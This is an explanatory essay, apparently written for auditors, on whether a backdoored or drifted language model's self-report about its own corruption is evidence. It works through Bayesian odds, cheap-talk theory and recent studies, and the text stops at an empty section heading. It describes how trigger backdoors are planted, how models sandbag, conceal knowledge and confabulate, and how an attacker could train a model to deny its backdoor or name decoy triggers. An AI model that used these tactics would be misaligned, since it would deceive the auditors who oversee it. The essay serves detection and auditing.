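# When a possibly corrupted AI model's report about its own corruption is evidence

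## What is a corrupted model, and what could it report?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions about itself as fluently as questions about anything else. A self-report is a model's statement about its own state, dispositions or history. A model is corrupted if a deliberate or accidental change to its weights, internal activity or context makes it act against what its developer or user intends. Self-reports interest people who check models for safety because tests for corruption are slow and miss things, while asking a question takes almost no time or effort.

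Suppose an auditor downloads a model from a public repository and worries that it contains a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, sets it off. According to *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), such an auditor can realistically count on having only the model and an idea of which behaviour would be alarming. The auditor has no training data, no clean copy for comparison and no hint of the trigger, and can't be sure that the model has a backdoor at all. One search method tested in the paper tries about 24,000 candidate strings on about 150 prompts each, or about 3.6 million trials for one model, and its candidates included the planted trigger, which no real auditor would be given. The auditor could instead ask the model whether it has a backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a prompt for this, which defines a backdoor, puts the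 model in "self-inspection mode" and requests a diagnosis. Suppose the auditor sends a similar prompt, and the model answers no, it is a helpful assistant with no hidden behaviours.

How much that "no" is worth depends on how a model produces any answer at all.

### How a model runs and how it learns

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Qwen3-14B, the open model used for most of the experiments in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026), has 40 layers. Each layer computes something from the token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model uses the total after the last layer to compute a probability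 for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Qwen3-14B has roughly 14 billion of them. The activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers that arise when the layers run on a particular text, so they change with every input. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the activations, so adding a certain list of numbers to the residual stream strengthens the concept and subtracting it weakens it. The context is the text the model is working on: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies.

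The model has no component reserved for questions about itself. It processes "Do you have a backdoor?" through the same layers as a question about the boiling point of ethanol, and it generates both answers token by token.

The weights come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this next-token prediction on a small set of curated dialogues, which teaches the model to answer as an assistant. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the weights are adjusted towards producing the kind they prefer, often using a second network trained to predict their choices. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) illustrates the proportions with about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining text and about 0.6 billion tokens of example dialogue.

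Šekrst points out that no one checks the model's statements about itself against its internal state at any of these stages. Šekrst also traced the origin of the stock sentence in which chatbots deny being conscious. It is rare in the pretraining text but common in the small set of dialogues that people chose for fine-tuning. The study used small models and concerned consciousness rather than backdoors. Still, "I have no hidden behaviours" could easily have a similar origin, as something an assistant in a training dialogue would write.

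Most developers who fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes do not retrain all of it. A common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter. A layer that multiplied its input x by a weight matrix W now outputs Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 (the length of their short side) together hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Adapters are therefore easy to make and share, and users often merge a downloaded one into a model after only a quick look at how it behaves.

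### Where the corruption sits

Most of the cases that worry auditors are in the model's weights. To plant one of their backdoors, Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned models to label messages as safe or unsafe. The training data included harmful messages both with the token "pls" attached, labeled "safe", and without it, labeled "unsafe". A model trained this way works as a filter unless a message contains "pls". With its strongest backdoor of this type, Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they used, passed 96 percent of harmful messages with the trigger and 8 percent without it.

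A model may also have a hidden aim, which can shape its behaviour wherever an opportunity arises. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to be covertly loyal to a particular principal. A model might also sandbag, which means performing below its real ability on a test. For example, it might know a good deal of dangerous chemistry but miss the questions on an exam that decides whether its developer may release it.

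A model's weights can also change for the worse without anyone intending it. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer-support dialogue and then wonders whether it still refuses harmful requests as firmly as before. To study such drift, they collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and ran them on 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks. Another language model graded every reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For each of 13 categories, such as cyberattacks or fraud, they measured drift as the difference between the fine-tuned model's average grade and the original model's.

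A model's activations can be corrupted without changing its weights. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with a method called concept injection. It recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters, subtracted the activations on a comparison text, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model was processing something else. The change doesn't show in the weights or the visible text. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named such injections about a fifth of the time under the best settings.

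An outsider can tamper with text in the context that the model takes for its own words. Lindsey asked models which word came to mind on reading a sentence, forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant it. They typically said it was an accident. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of insertion: a half-finished train of thought, roughly the first 25 words of an answer, and a whole earlier reply. When asked afterwards whether any of the text was foreign, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 percent of insertions that ran against its own preferences, and never flagged an untouched conversation. With the most effective form of questioning, it caught 95 percent of the planted trains of thought, so the low figures partly reflect how the researchers asked. The context can also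 contain a hidden aim. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers wrote one into the model's instructions, let the model carry it out, and then interrogated it.

The location of the corruption determines what a model would have to do to report it. A secret instruction in the context is text that the model can read back. An injected concept is active when the question arrives, but ordinary training gives a model no practice in describing its activations. A backdoor is harder still to report, because the weights contain it as a disposition to compute one thing when the trigger appears. The auditor's question does not contain the trigger, so the relevant computation may never start. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) make a related conjecture about tendencies in general. They suggest that how often a model does something across many situations is a property of the weights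 as a whole, which no single run of the network represents.

The conjecture may be too pessimistic for some cases. Kutsyk and Zieliński fine-tuned a model to respond to numbers with the names of formerly German cities, such as Danzig, and its activations appeared to carry a trace of "Germanness" even on unrelated prompts. A model could in principle draw on such a trace in its report.

### What a report could state

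A complete report from the "pls" model would state that something is wrong, that the model passes harmful messages as safe, that the token "pls" triggers this, and that doctored examples in the fine-tuning data caused it. A model can get one of these right and the others wrong, and some are more useful to an auditor than others.

At a minimum, a corrupted model could report that something has happened to it without identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiments on large open models and found that the models could often detect that something had happened but not identify it. When asked to name the concept, they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". An auditor who heard only the guess would look in the wrong place, but the report that something had happened would still be a reason to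 look.

A model's description of what is wrong with it can be correct but too narrow. The fine-tuning data for the model trained on German cities contained no nationalist text, yet the model began to bring up German nationalism and imperial and Nazi-era history unprompted. If it reported only that it uses the name Danzig for Gdańsk, the report would be true, but an auditor could have learned the same thing from the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński separately scored reports that named the general tendency, because someone reading the data would have missed it.

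The trigger is the part an auditor can act on fastest, since anyone can type it in and watch what happens, but a report can easily leave it out. One of the models in the same study switched to French whenever a prompt contained a rare marker. The study counted a report as correct if it mentioned the switch to French, even if it left out the marker. Sometimes the actual trigger differs from the one the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, but in one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, up to 97 percent of the time. A report that repeated the attacker's specification would have been wrong about that model.

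Ordinary models have little information about where their behaviour came from. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each training dataset a tag and trained a model to add the right tag to its answer whenever a special token opened the prompt, a harmless use of the same mechanism as a backdoor. Across five datasets, the tags were right about 96 percent of the time. A separate small classifier that saw only the finished answers did slightly better, so this accuracy alone doesn't show that the model had information an outsider lacked. Stronger evidence came when the researchers cut the answers down to single letters. On one dataset, the outside methods then became much less accurate, while the model's own tags remained reliable. The method helps a developer who labelled the data before training, but an auditor who has only a downloaded model file has no such labels.

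### How a report can fail

The model in the opening example may have answered no because it does not know. This seems to be the case with unintended drift after fine-tuning. Yoshida and colleagues asked fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, without any special preparation, whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The models set aside for testing answered correctly 12.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. A score so far below chance suggests a stock answer, or answers that fitted none of the options, rather than honest guesswork. A model that does not know may also sound as if it does. Lindsey forced the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's response and injected the concept of bread ahead of it. The model accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. This is confabulation, an invented account that sounds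 sincere.

A model may also contain information that it cannot express. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests fourteen models for a counterpart to the human experience of having a word on the tip of the tongue. Each model failed to produce between 132 and 521 words that it could recognise. The models' reports of having a word on the tip of the tongue bore little relation to these failures. One model made 4 such reports and another made 1,468.

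A corrupted model might instead know about its corruption and conceal it. Kutsyk and Zieliński, following earlier research, count a model as knowing a fact if it states the fact under some conditions, even if it suppresses it under most. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests ways of getting at what a model withholds, using Chinese models that censor certain subjects and so did not have to be constructed for the experiment. Concealment in this sense doesn't require a plan or a wish to deceive, since a model may deny something because it learned to in training.

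The auditor sees the same "no" in each case. Blandfort and Pawar, who list more points at which a self-report can go wrong, note that a refusal to answer is at least visible. Confabulation, an answer based on a second-hand picture of what AI assistants are like, and a consistent false report can all produce identical transcripts. To tell them apart, the auditor has to change the conditions and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's activations, for instance with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from them.

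### The witness is the suspect

The same weights that would produce the hidden behaviour also produce the model's answer about it. An investigator who distrusts a human witness can question someone else, but an auditor questioning the model has only the model to ask. Anyone who could train the trigger "pls" into the model could have used the same tools to train it on a few hundred dialogues in which it denies having a backdoor.

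This problem can arise without an attacker. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to avoid certain ingredients. Fine-tuning raised compliance from 4 to 90 percent but lowered the models' score for stating the rules when asked from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The models' verbal answers still indicated which ingredients they would avoid, and did so more accurately than a probe. The damage was therefore specific to listing the rules on request, which is exactly what an auditor would want a model to do.

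So the downloaded model's "no" comes from the system being tested. It can still be evidence that the model is clean, but only to the extent that a clean model would be more likely to give that answer than a corrupted one.

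## When should a self-report change an observer's mind?

An auditor who asks a model whether it is corrupted already has some level of suspicion. The auditor can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief on new evidence, to work out whether the model's answer should raise that suspicion, lower it or leave it unchanged. This requires two rates. The detection rate, a, is the share of corrupted models that report their corruption when asked. The false positive rate, f, is the share of clean models that report corruption they don't have.

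If R is the report and the bar means "given", the theorem states:

P(corrupted | R) = P(R | corrupted) × P(corrupted) / P(R)

The same formula holds with "clean" in place of "corrupted". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(R) and leaves a rule about odds, meaning the probability that the model is corrupted divided by the probability that it is clean:

odds after the report = odds before × P(R | corrupted) / P(R | clean)

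The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is from a corrupted model than from a clean one. It equals a/f for an admission and (1 − a)/(1 − f) for a denial.

When a and f are equal, both ratios are 1 and the report should not change the auditor's suspicion. This can happen if models answer at random, or if they all give the same answer. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, a model asked a general question about itself tends to give generic claims that it is helpful and harmless. If clean and corrupted models do this equally often, the claim provides no evidence of whether a model is corrupted, even when it is true. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found a similar result in open models, whose discrete reports about tampering with their own computation carried no detectable information.

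### A worked example

In an example with made-up numbers, an auditor asks 1,000 downloaded models whether they are corrupted. 100 of them are, so the prior probability of corruption is 10 percent. If 40 percent of the corrupted models (a) and 2 percent of the clean ones (f) admit to corruption, the auditor gets 40 true admissions and 18 false ones. An admission therefore raises the probability of corruption to about 69 percent. The other 942 models deny it, and 60 of those are corrupted, so a denial lowers the probability to about 6.4 percent.

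Suppose that whoever corrupted the 100 models also trained them to deny it, and a falls to 1 percent. One corrupted model says it is corrupted, and so do the same 18 clean ones. An admission now lowers the probability of corruption to about 5.3 percent, and a denial leaves it at about 10 percent.

The same admission supports the opposite conclusion after the training, which removed nearly all the true admissions and left the false ones. A model that admits to corruption is now most likely a clean model making a mistake. An auditor who didn't know about the training would still put the chance of corruption at 69 percent after seeing an admission.

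The auditor rarely knows which case applies and has to average over them. If half of the corrupted models report at the 40 percent rate and the other half, trained to deny, report at the 1 percent rate, an admission raises the probability of corruption to about 53 percent and a denial lowers it to about 8.3 percent. A denial also makes it more likely that a corrupted model was trained to deny, since such models make up half of all corrupted models but 62 percent of those that answer no.

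### Why admissions weigh more than denials

In the first version of the example, an admission multiplied the odds of corruption by 20, while a denial cut them by only about two fifths. Some imbalance is unavoidable when admissions are rare, because the two revised probabilities, weighted by how often each report occurs, must average to the original 10 percent. An admission, which occurs 6 percent of the time, can therefore move the estimate much further than a denial, which occurs 94 percent of the time.

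The strength of an admission as evidence also depends on different rates from the strength of a denial. Lowering f, the rate at which clean models falsely admit corruption, from 2 percent to 0.5 percent would raise the probability of corruption after an admission from 69 to 90 percent, but it would hardly change the probability after a denial. Even if clean models never made a false admission, that probability would stay above 6 percent, because 60 of the 100 corrupted models would still deny being corrupted. For a denial to divide the odds of corruption by 20, corrupted models would have to admit their corruption about 95 percent of the time. It is therefore much easier to make admissions strong evidence of corruption than to make denials strong evidence against it.

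Even using an admission as an alarm requires a lot of testing. Researchers estimate a, the rate at which corrupted models admit corruption, on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. They estimate f, the rate of false admissions, on clean controls. If 50 clean controls produce no false admissions, f could still be as high as 6 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that f is below 2 percent takes about 150 clean controls with no false admissions. The prior also matters. If only one model in 1,000 is corrupted, an admission with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of corruption to about 2 percent, so an auditor who screened a whole repository would mostly follow up on clean models.

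### What the corruption does to the report

Rates measured on one kind of corruption may not hold for another, because corruption can leave the model's reporting intact, garble it, or control what the model reports.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes a case in which models could mostly still report their own corruption. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as good to evil, without seeing any examples of their own behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1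 is fully misaligned, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the retraining.

The self-ratings recovered faster than the behaviour. In the models trained on trivia, the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14 during the repair, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. An auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more complete than it was.

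*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), gives an example of garbled reporting. The team fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then gave each resulting model descriptions of a cautious AI system and a harmful one and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice chose the harmful system in 96 to 100 percent of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the cautious one every time. Yet the models trained on bad security and legal advice were among the most harmful of the six, giving at least one harmful answer in ten tries to more than 90 percent of the test questions.

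No one had trained these models to deny anything. The average detection rate across the six models would be about 50 percent, but that figure would not describe any one of them. The form of the question also mattered, because ratings showed a shift that the forced choice missed. The three models that chose the cautious system rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a graded scale, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

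Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model can call itself harmful without any access to its internal state. Training on harmful advice may push it into the role of a malicious assistant, and a malicious assistant would describe itself that way. This does not change the likelihood ratio, because an answer that is more common among corrupted models is evidence whatever produces it. It does affect whether the ratio applies to other kinds of corruption. A model that answers in character can reveal corruption that changes the character, but it would probably not reveal a backdoor that leaves the character unchanged until the trigger appears.

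A garbled report can also name the wrong behaviour. An introspection adapter is a small trained add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviours it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that when an existing adapter missed the real behaviour, it named a false one more than 95 percent of the time. Such a report might still correctly indicate that something is wrong, but only if the adapter doesn't also report problems in clean models.

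### When an attacker controls the answer

If corruption controls a model's report, the observer faces a problem that economists have studied as cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a sender with private information who sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the sender is free to lie. For an AI model with a planted backdoor, the natural sender is the attacker, who decided through training what the model would answer.

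How much the receiver can learn depends on how closely the sender's interests match its own. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, covers the case where the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is. An attacker wants the auditor to approve a corrupted model, just as an honest developer wants approval for a clean one. If some answer made approval more likely, every attacker would train the model to give it, and the answer would stop separating corrupted models from clean ones. The only stable outcome is what game theorists call babbling, in which the message is unrelated to the truth (a equals f, in the terms used above) and the receiver ignores it.

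This also limits what an auditor could gain from the reversal in the worked example. If auditors treated admissions as reassuring, attackers would have a reason to train their models to make a few. Once *a* rose from 1 percent to 2 percent, the rate for clean models, an admission would carry no information.

If the sender and receiver disagree less sharply, some information gets through. Wolitzky works through a case that fits the auditor quite well. Let t measure how far a model can be trusted, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The auditor wants to grant the model an amount of access equal to t, and the sender wants it to have a little more, t + b. The auditor can't trust an exact figure, because the sender would always overstate it. But the sender can credibly report "low" or "high" if the boundary between them is at 1/2 − 2b. When b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the auditor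 grants 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A sender whose model is exactly at the boundary would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it has no reason to prefer one message. As b grows the boundary moves down, and when b reaches 1/4 the boundary is at 0, so the sender can no longer credibly report "low". Sobel and Crawford proved a more general result, that every equilibrium divides the possible truths into ranges and that closer preferences make communication more informative.

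The worst case is babbling, in which the report carries no information. This case assumes an attacker who expected the question and succeeded in training the model to give a chosen answer. Accidental corruption involves no attacker, and a careless attacker may never have thought about self-reports. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that cheap talk generally works and the view that no one should ever believe it.

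### Statements against interest

Another reason an admission seems to deserve more trust than a denial is that it hurts whoever makes it. Courts normally exclude statements made out of court, but for this reason the *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, the rules also require corroborating circumstances.

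In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves falsely. Reginald Harris had confessed to transporting 19 kilograms of cocaine found in his rental car, and had named another man, Williamson, as the owner. The court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that are themselves incriminating, since mixing a damaging truth with falsehoods is an effective way to lie. Harris's first account included an invented story about a delivery to a dumpster. By the same logic, if a model admits to a minor flaw and adds that it is otherwise safe, the admission does not support the claim of safety.

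The argument transfers badly to models in one respect, because it assumes a speaker who knows the truth and has something to lose. A fine-tuned model may not know about its flaw or have any stake in hiding it. An admission is still strong evidence if f is low, meaning that clean models seldom admit to corruption. Ordinary training may keep f low by giving models a strong habit of calling themselves harmless, but this has to be measured.

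People do confess to things they haven't done. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that false confessions contributed to nearly 30 percent of the convictions in the United States that DNA evidence later overturned. This is not a false positive rate, because it covers only people who were wrongly convicted, not all innocent people who were questioned. Some people volunteer false confessions, as about 200 did after Charles Lindbergh's son was kidnapped in 1932. Others confess to end an interrogation, and a few come to believe they are guilty.

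In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) measured the true and false confession rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Students solved logic problems alongside an accomplice of the researchers. In half the cases, the accomplice asked for help on a problem that each was supposed to solve alone. The experimenter then accused every student of sharing answers and asked for a signed confession. He played down the offence with some students, offered some a deal, and did both with others. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published rates.

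| Interrogation | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Confession multiplies the odds of guilt by | Refusal multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 0.57 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 0.33 |
| Playing down the offence | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 0.23 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 0.23 |

Pressure produced more true confessions but made each confession weaker evidence of guilt. If the prior probability of guilt were 10 percent, a confession obtained without either tactic would raise it to 46 percent, while one obtained with both would raise it to 18 percent. Refusing to confess under both tactics was much stronger evidence of innocence than refusing without them.

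A prompt can put similar pressure on a model. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained their own reporting adapter on answers that already began with "Yes", followed by the start of a sentence about what a user might find unusual. This may be a good way to bring out a hidden behaviour, but an admission obtained this way can only be judged against the rate at which clean models "confess" under the same prompt. Using the false positive rate from a neutral question would make the admission seem like much stronger evidence than it is.

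Reading the transcript for signs of sincerity is unlikely to help. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005), police investigators and students judged ten confessions by prison inmates, five of which were made up for the study. The investigators were generally less accurate than the students but more confident.

### Asking ten times

Asking the same model again takes little effort, so an auditor might ask ten times and count each answer as separate evidence. In the first version of the worked example, one denial multiplies the odds of corruption by 0.61. Ten denials counted this way would lower the probability of corruption from 10 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

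The calculation is valid only if every corrupted model has the same 40 percent chance of admitting its corruption each time. But a detection rate of 40 percent could also mean that 40 percent of corrupted models always admit it and 60 percent never do. In that case, denials after the first add no evidence, and the probability stays at 6.4 percent. To get the correct figure, an observer has to calculate the chance of ten denials separately for each corrupted model and then average the results. Using the average admission rate for every model makes the denials look like stronger evidence than they are.

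The second possibility is plausible. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model 150 versions of their question, ten times each, and the insecure-code, security and legal models identified with the cautious system every time. An auditor who repeated the question would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Asking with a graded scale instead revealed a sign of trouble.

An auditor can also go wrong by asking until the model admits something. If a clean model has a 2 percent chance of a false admission each time, it has an 18 percent chance of at least one in ten tries. If corrupted models give the same answer every time, ten tries still detect only 40 percent of them. The likelihood ratio for "admitted at least once" is then only about 2.2, and the probability of corruption rises to about 20 percent instead of 69. Repetition does show how stable the answer is, and ten admissions out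 of ten would be stronger evidence than one, so the auditor has to keep all ten answers.

### Testimony and leads

So far we have treated the report as testimony, whose value depends on how often corrupted and clean models would make it. A report can also give the auditor something to test. If a model names the token "pls" as its trigger, the auditor can add "pls" to some harmful messages and see how the model responds.

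*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economic theory paper, draws a related distinction between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. A suspect model can still name a false trigger, but the auditor can expose the lie by trying that trigger.

A trigger named by the model can be worth testing even if the model is almost always wrong. Testing one named trigger on 150 prompts takes 150 trials, while the search that Hughes and colleagues tested takes about 3.6 million. If only one named trigger in a hundred were correct, the auditor would still need only about 15,000 trials to find each real one.

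Once an observer has tested a reported trigger and found that it works, the model's honesty hardly matters. The strongest backdoored filter passed 96 percent of harmful messages with "pls" attached. If a clean filter would pass 8 percent, a single such message that gets through multiplies the odds of corruption by 12. Trying a few dozen messages both with and without "pls" would leave little doubt.

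A detail in a self-report should change an observer's mind only if the questioner did not supply it. In *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, Garrett (2015) examined 66 false confessions by people whom DNA tests later cleared. Of these, 62 contained details that supposedly only the culprit could have known. Garrett concludes that the suspects most likely learned them during interrogation, from police who already knew them. Similarly, an auditor whose prompt gives "pls" as an example of a trigger should give little weight to the model repeating it, though the token is still worth testing. If the model names a trigger that no one suspected and the trigger then works, it can't have come from the auditor.

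Testing a trigger that the model named proves less when the test fails than when it succeeds. If corrupted models name their real trigger 5 percent of the time, a trigger that does nothing rules out only that 5 percent, and an attacker could train a model to mislead auditors by naming decoys. The model's admission should still carry somewhat less weight after a failed test. In 19 of the 66 cases that Garrett examined, DNA tests had already excluded the defendant at the time of conviction, but the confession outweighed them.

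Only an admission can give an auditor a lead to test. A denial such as "I have no hidden behaviours" gives the auditor nothing to try, so the auditor has only the model's word for it unless the model also supplies something that others can check for themselves, such as a proof.

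## How accurate are ordinary models about themselves?

A corrupted model is unlikely to describe itself more accurately than a clean one does. The accuracy of ordinary models' self-reports is therefore a rough guide to how much an auditor can learn by simply asking a model about itself.

### Privileged access

A model can be right about itself without having looked inward. If Claude answers that Anthropic made it, it probably learned this from its training data or its instructions. Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows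 them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

On a stricter definition, a model introspects if it learns about its internal states through a process that is more reliable than any available to a third party at equal or lower computational cost. This advantage is called privileged access. If a model lacks it, an auditor could give the same transcript to a second model that is not under suspicion, and that model could judge it just as well.

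Song and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. The software picks token i with a probability proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is the score the network gives the token and T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a 90 percent chance at T = 1, its chance rises to about 99 percent at T = 0.5 and falls to 75 percent at T = 2.

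Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge from it whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, each model judged sentences written by the others. The models were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's, and no better than chance at either.

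This test was hard because the software applies the temperature after the last layer, so the network never computes with it and can only infer it from the words already picked. A model could fail the test and still have some access to its own activations, which concept injection tests for. But the first experiment shows how easily an inference from visible text can be mistaken for self-knowledge. If the researchers had not varied the request, a model that called its temperature high after every wild sentence might have seemed to know its temperature.

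### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found better evidence of privileged access. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even or odd. They then gave the models the sequence in a separate conversation and compared their responses with their predictions.

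Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour raised its average accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 percent on datasets not used in training. The researchers also trained GPT-4o to predict the behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B, using the same examples that Llama was trained on. Llama still predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so Llama was apparently drawing on information that the examples did not contain.

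Another of their experiments is closer to the auditor's problem. They took a model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it to behave differently, without giving it any examples of predictions about the new behaviour. Its predictions about itself shifted with its behaviour. Corruption is often also a change in behaviour caused by training, so a corrupted model's report might reflect that change.

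This probably won't help much. The method worked for short answers but not for tasks such as predicting a property of a story the model would write, and the training did not carry over to related tests of self-awareness. A model that an auditor downloads has usually had no such training, and models without it did no better than the simple guessing rule.

Even when the ability is real, it may also be of little use to an auditor. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, which means it internally computes its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then reads off the property it was asked about. An auditor who asked the "pls" model how it would label a harmful message containing "pls" would already have to know the trigger, and could just as easily send the message.

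### What models say and what they do

An auditor usually wants to know about a model's tendencies, such as whether it gives in to pressure, rather than about one answer. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' reports of their own tendencies with their behaviour on four tasks. The tasks were a card game in which turning over more cards means more reward and more risk, a sycophancy test based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a test of confidence calibration, and a measure of stereotyped associations.

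The researchers used two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, the broad personality traits that psychologists use most often, with items such as being a cautious person. The other asked about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. Each model answered under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and instructions. The researchers then calculated the correlation between its answers and its behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect inverse.

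The Big Five scores did not predict the models' behaviour. Only 3 of 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and two of the three were in the wrong direction. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better, as long as the model answered them and did the task in the same conversation. The average correlation, excluding the stereotype task, was then 0.40, about what psychologists find between people's stated intentions and their actions. That still accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in behaviour.

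Most of the relationship disappeared for some tasks when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations:

| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (calibrated confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Across separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation overall. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

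The sycophancy result arose because models that had just answered questions about agreeing with others acted on those answers, which were still in their context. Their questionnaire answers were fairly similar in both settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). An auditor who asks a model about a behaviour and tests it in the same conversation may therefore find that the report matches the behaviour because the question influenced it. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for this reason.

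On the stereotype task, the more strongly a model stated that it intended to be unbiased, the more stereotyped its associations were, and this held across conversations. An auditor who knew about this inverse relationship could still learn from the statement, but one who took the statement at face value would be worse off than one who ignored it.

Giving the models a character to play did not help. With 30 personas, their self-descriptions became more consistent between conversations in three quarters of cases, but all nine models that had failed across conversations still failed. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that a model is describing its own behaviour.

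These correlations compare a model with itself under different conditions, but an auditor needs to know whether corrupted models describe themselves differently from clean ones. A model that fails to track small variations in itself could still reveal a large change.

Psychologists wrote most of these questionnaires for people, but models also did badly on one designed for them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested the models with 300 new items on things that language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding explanations that no one asked for. Each model answered every item 30 times. The models' answers matched their behaviour on only one trait, verbosity.

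### Separate internal directions for words and actions

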